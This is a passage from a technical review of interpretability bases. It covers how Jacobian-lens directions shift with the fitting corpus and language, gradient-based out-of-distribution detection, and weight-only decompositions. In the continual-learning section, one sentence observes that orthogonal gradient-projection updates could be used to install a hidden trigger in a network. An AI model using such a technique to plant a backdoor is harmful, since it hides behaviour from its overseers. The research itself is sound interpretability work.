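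Other researchers have used similarly small samples. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos, but not in poetry or arithmetic. The review suggests that experimenter error or a weaker model may explain the failures, and doesn't test whether more prompts would have helped. The same team fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight high-end processors. That lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they checked it only lightly.

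Early layers may need more data than late ones. *JLence*, a small reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models, reports that the earliest useful layers were noisy with small fitting datasets and visibly cleaner with a larger Wikipedia sample. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Darkness" when asked what it feared. At the position of the answer, the lens gave the Chinese word for "unknown" a probability of about 0.4 with the small dataset and about 0.7 with the Wikipedia sample.

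Researchers can also check whether the average settles as they add prompts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used 1,000 Wikipedia passages for each of three models and tracked the relative shift of the running mean. By the end, the shift was at most 0.016 for the lenses of one model, Huginn, and about 0.005 for a Qwen lens. A running mean has to settle eventually, because the thousandth prompt has a weight of only one in a thousand. The mean over a different dataset, such as 1,000 recipes, would also settle, but possibly at a different matrix.

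### How far the directions themselves move

None of these tests compares one set of directions with another. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, made that comparison for an image model. Their aim was to measure how different two pictures look to a person. They computed the sensitivity matrix from the first block of the image encoder DINOv2-S to its final output, averaged over crops from 100 photographs, and kept the top 64 of 384 eigenvectors. They then refitted these directions on other samples and measured the *subspace overlap*:

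$$\text{overlap}=\frac1k\,\|U^{\top}\tilde U\|_F^2 .$$

The columns of $U$ and $\tilde U$ are the two sets of $k=64$ directions, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is the average share of a direction's squared length that lies inside the other subspace. It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages $64/384=0.167$ for random ones.

| Refit | Overlap with a 100-image fit |
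|---|---|
| 1 image (median) | 0.72 |
| 10 images | 0.877 |
| 25 images | 0.916 |
| Disjoint halves of 50 images, two random seeds each | 0.935 to 0.963 |
| Next block as the target instead of the final output | 0.510 |

Even a single image recovers most of the subspace, so this encoder's Jacobians share a lot of structure across photographs. The overlap figures for the halves are somewhat inflated, because the full fit includes the images in each half. Two halves would probably overlap less with each other than with the full fit.

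Changing the target layer had a much larger effect than changing the sample. It reduced the overlap to 0.510 and the average correlation between the resulting distances and human ratings from 0.913 to about 0.88. Changing the number of images moved that correlation by less than 0.002.

All 100 photographs came from one collection, DIV2K, so these results don't show whether X-rays or cartoons would produce different directions. Saini and colleagues call their directions a property of the encoder alone, but they also advise refitting them on about 100 representative images when moving to a new domain. That advice is sensible because their stability tests cover only resampling.

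### Fitting the lens in another language

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how the source of the text affects a J-lens by fitting lenses on different languages for two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. In the main comparison, they averaged Jacobians over 100 English or 100 Chinese texts from C4, a collection of web pages, to fit each lens. They then ran the same 80 prompts through each model, took the activation at the last position of each prompt at four layers, and decoded it with every lens. Because the activations were the same, any difference in the top-ranked token came from the lens. They call the dependence of the decoded output on the text used to fit the lens *corpus conditionality*.

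Two lenses fitted on different English texts might also disagree, so the comparison needs a baseline. For Ministral, He and colleagues fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of 100 texts. For Qwen, they fitted one lens per language and size, but repeated the comparison with 300 texts per lens and added German. They also fitted ridge lenses, which use regularised linear regression instead of Jacobians. The table shows how often two lenses ranked different tokens first, from the earliest of the four layers to the latest.

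| Lenses compared | Earliest | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral-3-8B, layers 22, 26, 28, 31** | | | | |
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B, layers 21, 24, 26, 29** | | | | |
| English and Chinese, 100 texts | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
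| English and Chinese, 300 texts | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| English and German, 100 texts | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| English and German, 300 texts | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| English and Chinese, ridge | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| English J-lens and English ridge | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

The Ministral results are the strongest evidence that the language matters. Lenses fitted in different languages disagreed on 64% to 100% of prompts, compared with 1% to 10% for lenses fitted in the same language. At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses never agreed, but each agreed with its own refit on at least 90% of prompts, so noise can't explain the difference between languages.

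There are no same-language refits for Qwen, but the larger fits help show whether small samples caused most of the disagreement. Tripling the number of texts should cut sampling error by about 40%, so if small samples were the main cause, the lenses fitted on 300 texts should have agreed noticeably more often. However, no figure changed by more than 7 percentage points.

The German results show that the effect doesn't depend on a change of script. At the earliest layer, the English and German lenses disagreed at least as often as the English and Chinese ones, even though He et al. excluded words that look alike in English and German. By the latest layer, disagreement with German had fallen below 30%, while disagreement with Chinese remained above 60%.

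The problem also occurs with the ridge lenses, so it isn't specific to Jacobians. Changing the method on the same English dataset also changed the top token on 49% to 92% of prompts, about as often as changing the language did. As in the image study, the dataset is only one of several choices that can change the result.

### London in two languages

One of the prompts states in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and then asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens ranks "London" first, while the Chinese lens ranks 伦敦, the Chinese word for "London", first.

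A simplified example, which ignores normalisation, shows that a small change is enough to cause this. Suppose the lens turns the activation into two numbers, one for the concept of London and one for language, which is positive for English and negative for Chinese. Let the unembedding row for "London" be (1, 0.5) and the row for 伦敦 be (1, −0.5).

| Lens | Decoded activation | Score of "London" | Score of 伦敦 |
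|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 0.4) | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | (4, −0.4) | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The top token changes although the two decoded activations are only about 11 degrees apart. In a count of how often the top tokens differ, this case counts the same as one in which the second lens's top token is "Paris".

He and colleagues separated such cases by splitting each token's score into contributions from a dictionary of features learned from the unembedding matrix. They used the same dictionary for every lens and called the feature with the largest contribution *dominant*. In the London example, the same feature is dominant for both words.

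In the later layers, the lenses often chose different tokens but had the same dominant feature. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens on 51% of prompts but had the same dominant feature on 75%. Even if the feature matched on all of the 49% of prompts where the tokens matched, it must also have matched on at least 26% of prompts where the tokens differed, as a share of all prompts. Across all layers, the feature matched in 44% of the cases where Qwen's lenses chose different tokens, and in 60% to 61% of such cases for Ministral. At Qwen's earliest layer, it matched in only 26% to 28% of the English–Chinese comparisons, so many of the differences there probably go beyond translation.

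He et al. also compared the full list of contributions to each lens's top token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions. The average was 0.98 to 0.99 for Ministral lenses fitted in the same language and about 0.70 between English and Chinese on both models. The average between languages stayed above 0.50 after they removed the dominant features, so the similarity wasn't due to a single feature. Pairs of different concepts from the same type of task scored below 0.10. The English and Chinese lenses therefore agree on much of the content, but clearly less than two lenses fitted in the same language.

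However, the figure of 0.70 doesn't measure subspace overlap, because each contribution multiplies a property of the token by a property of the decoded activation. In the simplified example, the contributions to "London" under the English lens are $4\times1=4$ and $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, and those to 伦敦 under the Chinese lens are $4\times1=4$ and $(-0.4)\times(-0.5)=0.2$. The two lists of contributions are identical even though the decoded activations differ. Two tokens can also have different lists under the same lens.

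### Equal scores, different directions

Gurnee and colleagues also varied the type of fitting data by restricting the distribution of prompts and leaving out certain token positions, such as the first few in each sequence or those following punctuation. They report that none of these changes gave "a meaningful improvement over the default". This seems at first to conflict with the language experiment.

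The two tests measured different things. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether another dataset would make a better lens by comparing average scores for reading concepts and for causal effects. He and colleagues compared what two lenses show for the same activation. Two lenses that each recover half of the expected concepts get equal scores, even if they recover opposite halves. In the London example, both lenses get full marks if either word counts as correct, but the Chinese lens scores lower if only "London" counts. In addition, the examples Gurnee and colleagues give of their changes concern token positions, and none is as drastic as replacing all the English text with Chinese.

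The same gap between quality and direction exists for the sensitivity matrix. Suppose one dataset gives two directions mean squared effects of 1 and 0.99, and another dataset gives them 0.99 and 1. An analyst who keeps only the top direction will choose perpendicular directions for the two datasets, yet using the wrong one loses only 1% of the sensitivity that a single direction could capture. Saini and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $A$ and $B$ are two sensitivity matrices, with top-$k$ directions $U_A$ and $U_B$, then

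$$0\le\operatorname{tr}(U_A^{\top}AU_A)-\operatorname{tr}(U_B^{\top}AU_B)\le 2\,\|A-B\|_{(k)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{(k)}$ is the sum of the $k$ largest singular values. The middle expression is the sensitivity lost by using the other dataset's directions. Unlike the Davis–Kahan bound on angles, this bound needs no gap between eigenvalues, so it can guarantee good performance even when the individual directions are unstable. When they refitted their own directions with fresh crops, the overlap was 0.962 and the loss was at most 0.35%.

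A change in the words a lens shows is also an imperfect measure of how far its directions have moved. In one model, Gurnee and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit-lens directions for the same token rose from near zero to about 0.7 over about 20 intermediate layers, yet the two lenses still rarely agreed on the top token. If two lenses rank tokens differently for the same activation and unembedding matrix, their mean Jacobians must differ. The rankings don't show by how much, and He and colleagues report no angles or subspace overlaps between their English and Chinese lenses.

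Gurnee and colleagues propose one reasonable way to compare two J-spaces, based on how well each approximates the model's activations. For each activation, they calculate the distance to the nearest point in each J-space and subtract one distance from the other. They define the distance between the two J-spaces as the root mean square of these differences over many activations.

The distance between two J-spaces can be zero even if the lenses label their directions differently. Suppose a Chinese lens had the same directions as an English lens, but with the labels swapped within every pair of translations, so that the English lens's "London" direction was labelled 伦敦 and vice versa. The two J-spaces would contain exactly the same points. A zero distance would therefore reassure someone who wants to know which part of an activation matters, but not someone who reads the labels. The distance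 also depends on a further dataset, which supplies the activations.

### Does the model think in English?

The labels matter for claims about which language a model thinks in. Gurnee et al. found English words in the J-lens at intermediate layers while the model processed a Chinese prompt, and took them as evidence that the intermediate computation happens in English. He et al. object that a lens fitted on Chinese can show Chinese words for the same activation. On 39 of their 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across the layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This split was less frequent with lenses fitted on 300 texts, so it may partly reflect small samples. It didn't occur for digits or for names whose expected token is the same in both languages.

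A likely cause is that the J-lens averages effects on upcoming words in the fitting texts. An activation that represents London mostly makes the model more likely to write 伦敦 in a Chinese text and "London" in an English one. A mixed dataset doesn't avoid the problem. In the simplified example, a lens fitted on a share $\varepsilon$ of Chinese text turns the activation into $(4,\;0.4-0.8\varepsilon)$. "London" ranks higher if less than half of the text is Chinese, and 伦敦 ranks higher if more than half is. The analyst would have to justify the proportions before drawing any conclusion from which word ranks higher.

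However, the fitting language doesn't fully determine the result. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, a public lens fitted on the English web collection FineWeb, includes an English prompt asking for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. A preliminary version of the lens, fitted on 100 prompts, showed the Chinese word for Italy alongside the English one at intermediate layers, and the Chinese word for "euro" at layer 27. Both the prompt and the fitting text were in English, so the Chinese words must reflect something about Qwen itself.

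*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises the separate concern that English tokens may have slightly longer unembedding vectors because they are more common, which would make their scores vary more and put them in lists of top words more often. Even so, the review says that Claude likely represents things in English by default, and suggests that Chinese models use a mixture. Its replication on Qwen compared English words for the intermediate concepts with their Chinese translations and reproduced the multilingual result. The lens used in that replication was fitted mostly on the Pile, which is largely English, so the objection from He and colleagues applies to it as well.

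English words in a lens's output are therefore weak evidence that the model computes in English if the lens was fitted mainly on English. The evidence would be stronger if a lens fitted only on Chinese also showed English words for a Chinese prompt. There is better evidence for which concept the model represents than for which language it uses, since both lenses in the London example point to the right city.

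### Comparisons still missing

No published study compares J-lenses fitted separately on code, chat and web text, although much of the data needed to do so exists. Ostrow and colleagues computed Jacobians on 16 kinds of text but reported only the pooled mean for each model. Separate means would be noisy with six prompts per dataset, though the noise could be estimated by splitting each dataset's prompts in half and comparing the two means.

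Public lenses could also be used to test this. The final FineWeb lens for Qwen3-8B combines four separate fits of 250 prompts each. Comparing the four fits would show how much the directions change with resampling, and comparing them with a Wikipedia lens would test the effect of a modest change of source. Yan and colleagues built Wikipedia lenses for the same model, and another public collection, *jacobian lens*, contains lenses fitted on 100 Wikipedia prompts. The lenses being compared would need the same target layer and excluded positions, since these choices can also change the directions.

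No one has tested how LIB changes with the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues fitted each model's basis on data from a single source. No one has reported how the leading directions of a language model's average gradient outer product change between kinds of text, either. The closest evidence is the overlap figures from the image encoder, but they come from a different kind of model and a single collection of photographs.

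Computing time is probably one reason for these gaps. Fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 prompts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one graphics processor, and they estimate that 1,000 prompts would take about 110 hours. At that rate, fitting two separate lenses on each of code, chat and web text, with 100 prompts per lens, would take about 66 hours, which is feasible for many laboratories.

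Such a test might not find differences as large as those between languages. English and Chinese have different words for the same concept, so a change of language can relabel a direction without changing what it represents. Code and prose share much of their vocabulary but often use it differently. For example, "return" is followed by a value in a program and often by a place or a person in a story. Averaging over one kind of text instead of the other might therefore keep many labels the same but change the effects associated with them in the lens. Counting the top tokens that differ could miss part of that change, so the comparison would also need to measure subspace overlaps.

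## Do unfamiliar inputs use directions that the basis leaves out?

An analyst usually has one basis and applies it to whatever input comes next. If that input is off-distribution, the network may respond to it along directions that the basis has dropped. A simple calculation can test for this. Let the columns of $U$ be the $k$ retained directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The *outside share* of an input $x$ is the part of its squared Jacobian that falls outside them:

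$$r(x)=\frac{\|J(x)(I-UU^{\top})\|_F^2}{\|J(x)\|_F^2}.$$

The outside share is 0 if the retained directions capture the whole Jacobian and 1 if they capture none of it. In the three-input toy network, a basis fitted on A and B retains only $h_1$, while the Jacobian at C involves only $h_2$, so C has an outside share of 1. The test requires a basis that leaves out some directions. The full set of J-lens directions usually spans the whole activation space, which makes the outside share 0 for every input.

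The outside share is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a gradient pointed in a random direction, its expected outside share would be $1-k/d$, where $k$ is the number of directions in the basis and $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. That is one-third for the 1,536 live directions of Gemma-2-2B. Familiar inputs can also have a high outside share. In the neutrino model, the leading direction captured none of the median event's sensitivity, so most events had an outside share near 1 even though they were ordinary. A useful baseline for new inputs is therefore the outside share of held-out inputs from the same source as the fitting dataset.

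### Gradients of weights and gradients of activations

Most of the published measurements come from *out-of-distribution detection*, a field that builds tests to flag inputs unlike a model's training data. They mostly use gradients with respect to the weights, which answer a different question. Suppose a layer multiplies its activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of some later quantity with respect to the result $Wh$. Then

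$$\text{gradient for the weights}=\delta h^{\top},\qquad \text{gradient for the activation}=W^{\top}\delta .$$

The weight gradient contains the activation. In a linear network with a single output $y=w^{\top}h$, the activation gradient is $w$ at every input, so a basis containing $w$ has an outside share of 0 for any input. The weight gradient is $h$, which can point in any direction. An unfamiliar input can therefore have a completely new weight gradient even though the network is still sensitive only to $w$. Results about weights are only suggestive for gradient-defined bases because they measure something different.

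### Weight gradients on unfamiliar images

*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) came closest to running the test, but with gradients taken with respect to weights rather than activations. They trained ResNet18, a network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. For each image, they computed the gradient of an energy function, which summarizes the class scores and needs no label. They centred and rescaled the gradients, found the 200 leading principal components over the training images, and measured how much of a new gradient's length lay outside their span.

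The average length ratio was 0.08 for held-out CIFAR-10 images and 0.87 for photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Squaring these ratios gives approximate outside shares of 0.7% and 76%. The shares depend heavily on how many components the basis keeps. With only 10, held-out CIFAR-10 images had an outside share of about 38%, which would have left much less room for a difference between the two datasets.

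House numbers are very unlike animals and vehicles, and the contrast seems to shrink for more similar datasets. Wu and colleagues built a detector from the 200 coordinates and set its threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The detector wrongly accepted 13% of the house numbers, but 41% of images from CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but different classes. How far an image's gradient departs from the familiar ones also depends on the network. On models trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, one version of the detector wrongly accepted none of the images from the Places dataset with ResNet50, but 57% with MobileNet-v2.

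Two other detectors are based on the numerator of the outside share. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) finds the weight directions that most influence predictions on the training data, then estimates how much weight changes orthogonal to them would alter the prediction for a new input. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) uses the length of the part of the new input's gradient that lies in weight directions where the training loss is nearly flat.

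Neither score divides by the total size of the gradient, so either can rise just because the gradient is longer. If two gradients each have 1% of their squared length outside the subspace, but one is ten times longer, the squared length of its outside part is 100 times larger. Such differences in size are common. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures curvature, meaning how sharply small changes to the weights affect a model. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 6.1 times higher on moderately unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and 16.9 times higher on very unfamiliar ones. This shows that the model is more sensitive to changes in its weights on unfamiliar images, but doesn't establish that it is sensitive in new directions.

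GradOrth sounds like a direct test of gradient directions but is mainly a test of activations. Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, pass a small sample of familiar images through a classifier and collect the activations entering its last layer. They keep enough singular directions, the columns of a matrix $M$, to cover 97% of the squared size of those activations. For a new image, they project the last layer's weight gradient onto these directions and treat a small result as a sign of unfamiliarity. Since the gradient is $\delta h^{\top}$, the score is

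$$\|\delta h^{\top}MM^{\top}\|_F=\|\delta\|\,\|M^{\top}h\|.$$

The score is low if the activation lies mostly outside the familiar directions or if $\delta$ is small. Dividing by the size of the whole gradient would cancel $\delta$, so the score would depend only on $h$.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Behpour and colleagues' method wrongly accepted 18.6% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 40.3% for GradNorm, an earlier method that uses the size of the whole gradient. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, the figures were 12.3% and 26.8%. Knowing which directions familiar activations occupy helps to recognise unfamiliar images, but the results don't show that later layers are sensitive to new directions on those images.

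### Training new tasks outside the old directions

Continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another, provides evidence about how much a network can learn using directions outside a given subspace. Ordinary training on a second task tends to overwrite what the network learned from the first. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) prevents this by keeping the new task's weight updates orthogonal to the directions that the old task used.

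After the first task, they collect activations at each layer and store the leading singular directions as the columns of a matrix $M$. While training on the next task, they remove the stored part of every weight gradient:

$$\nabla_W\;\leftarrow\;\nabla_W-\nabla_W MM^{\top}.$$

The total change $\Delta W$ is then zero along the stored directions. If an activation $h$ from the first task lies in their span, $\Delta W h=0$, so the layer's output for $h$ doesn't change. After each task, Saha and colleagues add to the memory only the directions it doesn't already contain.

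The method worked well on image classification. On ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, its average accuracy was 72.5%, with no measurable forgetting, compared with 79.6% for a network trained on all ten tasks at once. On a sequence of five different datasets, including house numbers, handwritten digits and clothing, its average accuracy was 91.2%, with slight forgetting, compared with 91.5% for a network trained on all five at once.

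The memory's growth gives a rough measure of overlap between tasks. In the same type of network, the five different datasets filled 78% of the available dimensions, and twenty tasks drawn from a single collection of photographs filled 76%. That averages roughly 16% per dataset and 4% per photograph task, which suggests that related tasks mostly reuse directions already in the memory. The lower average could also arise if each photograph task needed fewer directions, regardless of overlap.

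These experiments show that a network can learn new behaviour through weight changes that hardly affect old inputs. Someone could use this to install a hidden trigger. The experiments don't show that ordinary training separates tasks, because Saha and colleagues imposed the separation. The new task can also still use the old directions, since the method restricts only changes to the weights and leaves the existing weights in place. As in GradOrth, the stored directions describe where activations lie, not the directions to which later layers are most sensitive.

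### What low average curvature can hide

A rarely used computation can look unimportant in an average even if it is essential when used. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by deleting the weight components with the lowest average curvature from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data.

Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature with a product of two averages, one over activations and one over gradients, similar to the product from which Bushnaq and colleagues derived LIB. The averages covered about 20 million tokens from the model's training mixtures. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each average, defines a component of a weight matrix, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates that component's curvature. In three of the model's later MLP layers, they kept the components that supplied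 60% of the total curvature in two of the weight matrices and deleted the rest.

The effects differed sharply between kinds of task:

| Behaviour | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied passage | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

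Before the edit, the model could continue nearly all of the test passages from its training data word for word. After the edit, it could do so for 3.4% of them and for 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. Its general ability to predict text fell much less, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. In one school word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

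Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds. It fell by 78% relative to the original on questions about companies' chief executives, but barely changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city. One would expect this pattern if averaging hides directions that few inputs use.

Merullo and colleagues explain it by noting that the loss for a memorised passage is often sharply curved, but along a direction specific to that passage. Averaging over passages dilutes these directions. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions largely cancel, but both averages are built from squares, which can't cancel.

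The study gives limited evidence about off-distribution inputs. The memorised passages came from the same kind of text as the fitting dataset, so the edit shows the effect of low frequency within the distribution's support. The separation was also only partial, because both kinds of text activated both groups of directions. At one layer, memorised text activated the lower half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. Merullo and colleagues add that some low-curvature components may hold precise, sophisticated mechanisms, such as those for arithmetic, instead of memorised answers.

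The result also does not transfer directly to an activation basis. A component can have low curvature because activations rarely move along its input direction, because the loss is insensitive to its output direction, or both. The edit removed particular pairings of input and output directions, while truncating a basis removes a direction from the activation entirely. However, a sensitivity matrix is also an average, so it dilutes rare effects in the same way.

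### Activation gradients on unfamiliar images

In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) computed the gradient of a network's score for its predicted class with respect to the features in a late layer. They report that these gradients point in consistent directions around familiar images but are large and scattered around unfamiliar ones. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. They don't measure what share of the unfamiliar gradients lies outside the subspace spanned by the familiar ones, and scattered gradients could all lie within that subspace.

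Gu and colleagues argue that a model's confidence on an unfamiliar image often depends on a few features that happen to be large, so removing those features lowers the confidence sharply. Their detector sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero and checks how much confidence remains. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly accepted 7.9% of unfamiliar images, a lower rate than any method they compared it with.

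This success doesn't require any new directions. In many image classifiers, only a linear layer follows the features that Gu and colleagues modified, so the gradient of a class score is that class's row of weights for every image. A ten-class network has at most ten such gradients, and a basis that spans them has an outside share of 0 for every input. Any difference between familiar and unfamiliar images must come from the features' values or from which class the network predicts. New directions are more possible at earlier layers, because more nonlinear steps separate them from the output.

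No published study appears to report the outside share for a language model's activations on unfamiliar text. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four models, using 16 kinds of text. An analyst could make a first attempt by fitting a basis on 15 of those kinds and comparing the outside share on the sixteenth with the share on held-out prompts from the other 15.

### Directions that no small step reveals

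A basis can also miss a direction because the gradient is close to zero at every fitted input, although a large change would matter. An inactive ReLU unit is the simplest case. Attention gives a more gradual one. A transformer uses the softmax function to turn scores into attention weights that add up to 1. With two positions, if the first has a score $s$ and the second has a score of 0, the weight on the first is

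$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad \frac{dp}{ds}=p(1-p).$$

At $s=10$, nearly all the attention goes to the first position and the slope is about 0.000045, so the softmax is *saturated*. If $s$ is near 10 on every fitted input, a direction that controls $s$ will have almost no weight in the sensitivity matrix. At $s=0$ the slope is 0.25, and its square is about 30 million times larger than at $s=10$. A new input with $s$ near 0 would therefore show up in the outside share, provided the direction has no other large effects that would have kept it in the basis.

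It would not detect an input with $s=-10$. Nearly all the attention has moved to the second position, but the softmax has saturated again, so the slope is as small as before. The network behaves quite differently at the two inputs, yet the gradients there don't reveal which direction made the difference. Finding that direction requires a large intervention, such as replacing part of one activation with the corresponding part of another and observing the output.

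In the discussion of the online summary of LIB by Bushnaq and colleagues, a reader asked whether saturated softmaxes had caused the method's poor results on language models. The author doubted it, because evaluating gradients along a whole path from a baseline, rather than only at the data points, had given qualitatively similar results. The author also noted that an always-saturated softmax can carry at most one bit of information between two nodes, although that bit may be very important.

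Path gradients help in the softmax example, where the average slope along the path from $s=0$ to $s=10$ is 0.05, about 1,100 times the slope at the end. If saturation had been the main problem, such gradients should have produced a noticeably better basis, so the reply is good evidence that saturation was not the main reason LIB did poorly on ordinary text.

It is weaker evidence about off-distribution inputs, because a path covers only the activations between the baseline and a fitted input. For example, if the baseline is $h=0$ and the fitted inputs have $h$ between −1 and 1, the gradient of the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-5)$ is zero along every path, but an input with $h=6$ would still activate the unit. The point about a single bit is also less reassuring here, since a bit that never changes in the fitting dataset could be the one that distinguishes the unfamiliar behaviour.

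### The case for reuse

Models might handle most unfamiliar inputs with the same directions they use for familiar ones. A new input can combine known concepts in a new way without requiring the model to compute anything new. Training encourages this reuse, because a mechanism that works across many inputs reduces the loss more often than one that works for a few.

The weight-space experiments contain evidence both for and against the reuse of familiar directions. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Wu and colleagues found that unfamiliar gradients stayed within the range of familiar ones along roughly the first ten principal components and became noticeably larger only along later ones. The 200 leading components contained 24% of a house number's squared gradient, whereas they would contain about 0.002% of a random direction among 11 million weights. The other 76% lay outside those components,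 so the network's response to house numbers was largely new, although it also used the leading familiar directions heavily.

Merullo and colleagues' edit supports reuse for some tasks. After they removed the low-curvature components, the model kept almost all of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied passage. These tasks require the model to apply general procedures to the material in the prompt rather than recite a stored answer. The high-curvature components may therefore be enough for an unfamiliar prompt that mainly requires such reasoning, but they probably won't be enough for one that requires a rare fact or a memorised string.

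In activation space, the evidence that new inputs reuse the same directions is mostly indirect. Saini and colleagues studied an image encoder that used many of the same directions for different photographs, and Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps worked on prompts outside the fitting dataset. In both cases, the new inputs were fairly ordinary. Murphy and Brostow tested a larger change in input and found that directions fitted on text had predictable effects on photographs.

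Ostrow and colleagues give a mathematical picture of how reuse could work. Every J-lens token direction is a mixture of the same right singular vectors of the mean Jacobian:

$$v_k=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i^{\top}w_k)\,q_i,$$

where $q_i$ and $u_i$ are the right and left singular vectors, $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and $w_k$ is the unembedding row for token $k$. A word that never appeared in the fitting dataset still gets a direction, as a new mixture of existing ones. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, most words will draw mainly on the same few directions.

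However, their theory allows some inputs not to use the shared directions. It assumes that the mean squared size of the Jacobians' context-specific part is no greater than the squared size of their shared part. Because this limits only the average, one context in a thousand could have a context-specific response ten times as strong as the shared one and contribute only a tenth of what the assumption allows. The assumption sets no limit for contexts outside the fitting distribution.

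## Do bases computed from weights alone avoid dependence on data?

A gradient-defined basis can contain only directions that the network uses on the fitting dataset. A weight-only basis doesn't have this limit, because an analyst can compute it without running the network. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an early paper on one such method, says that the method raises "no concerns about data dependence". This is true of the fitting dataset, but training data still shapes the weights, and analysts often need data to decide which directions matter and what they mean.

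### Singular vectors of a weight matrix

A weight matrix $W$ turns an activation $h$ into $Wh$. Its right singular vectors form a basis for $h$, ranked by how far $W$ stretches them. If the target is $Wh$, the Jacobian is $W$ at every input, so the sensitivity matrix is $S=W^{\top}W$ for any dataset and gives the same ranking. The sensitivity matrix depends on the data only when the target lies beyond a nonlinearity.

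To interpret a singular vector, an analyst can multiply it by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens. In the later blocks of GPT-2 medium, many of the leading vectors produce recognisable groups of words, such as those about newspapers. *Beyond Components* splits single attention heads and MLP layers into singular directions and finds separate computations within them. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* uses the singular vectors of MLP weights instead of sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which need separate training.

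A weight matrix has no sampling error, but when two of its singular values are equal, it determines only the plane spanned by the corresponding singular vectors, not the individual vectors.

### Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer

A single matrix can't describe an ordinary MLP layer, because the layer applies a nonlinearity to each hidden unit. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a variant in which each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the activation. If unit $a$ has the weight vectors $w_a$ and $v_a$, it computes

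$$(w_a^{\top}h)(v_a^{\top}h)=h^{\top}\big(w_av_a^{\top}\big)h.$$

The analyst first picks an output direction, such as the unembedding row for the digit 5. Adding up the units' matrices in the proportions in which they affect that output gives one matrix. Only its symmetric part $B$ affects the result, so the output is

$$y=h^{\top}Bh=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i^{\top}h)^2,$$

where $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $B$. For example, if $y=h_1h_2$, the eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The formula then becomes the identity $h_1h_2=\tfrac14(h_1+h_2)^2-\tfrac14(h_1-h_2)^2$.

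Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier of this kind on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Two of the leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke at different positions. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

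They also tried the method on a puzzle from an interpretability contest, in which a classifier had to label images by their similarity to a particular picture of a 1 or to that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear network on the task, and its leading eigenvector showed the picture, so an analyst could have worked out the rule from the weights alone. Previous solvers had needed the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

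The method's main drawback is that it requires bilinear layers, which most language models don't have. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that further training can convert an existing model to use them. It also warns that the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers decomposed together.

### Features learned from the unembedding matrix

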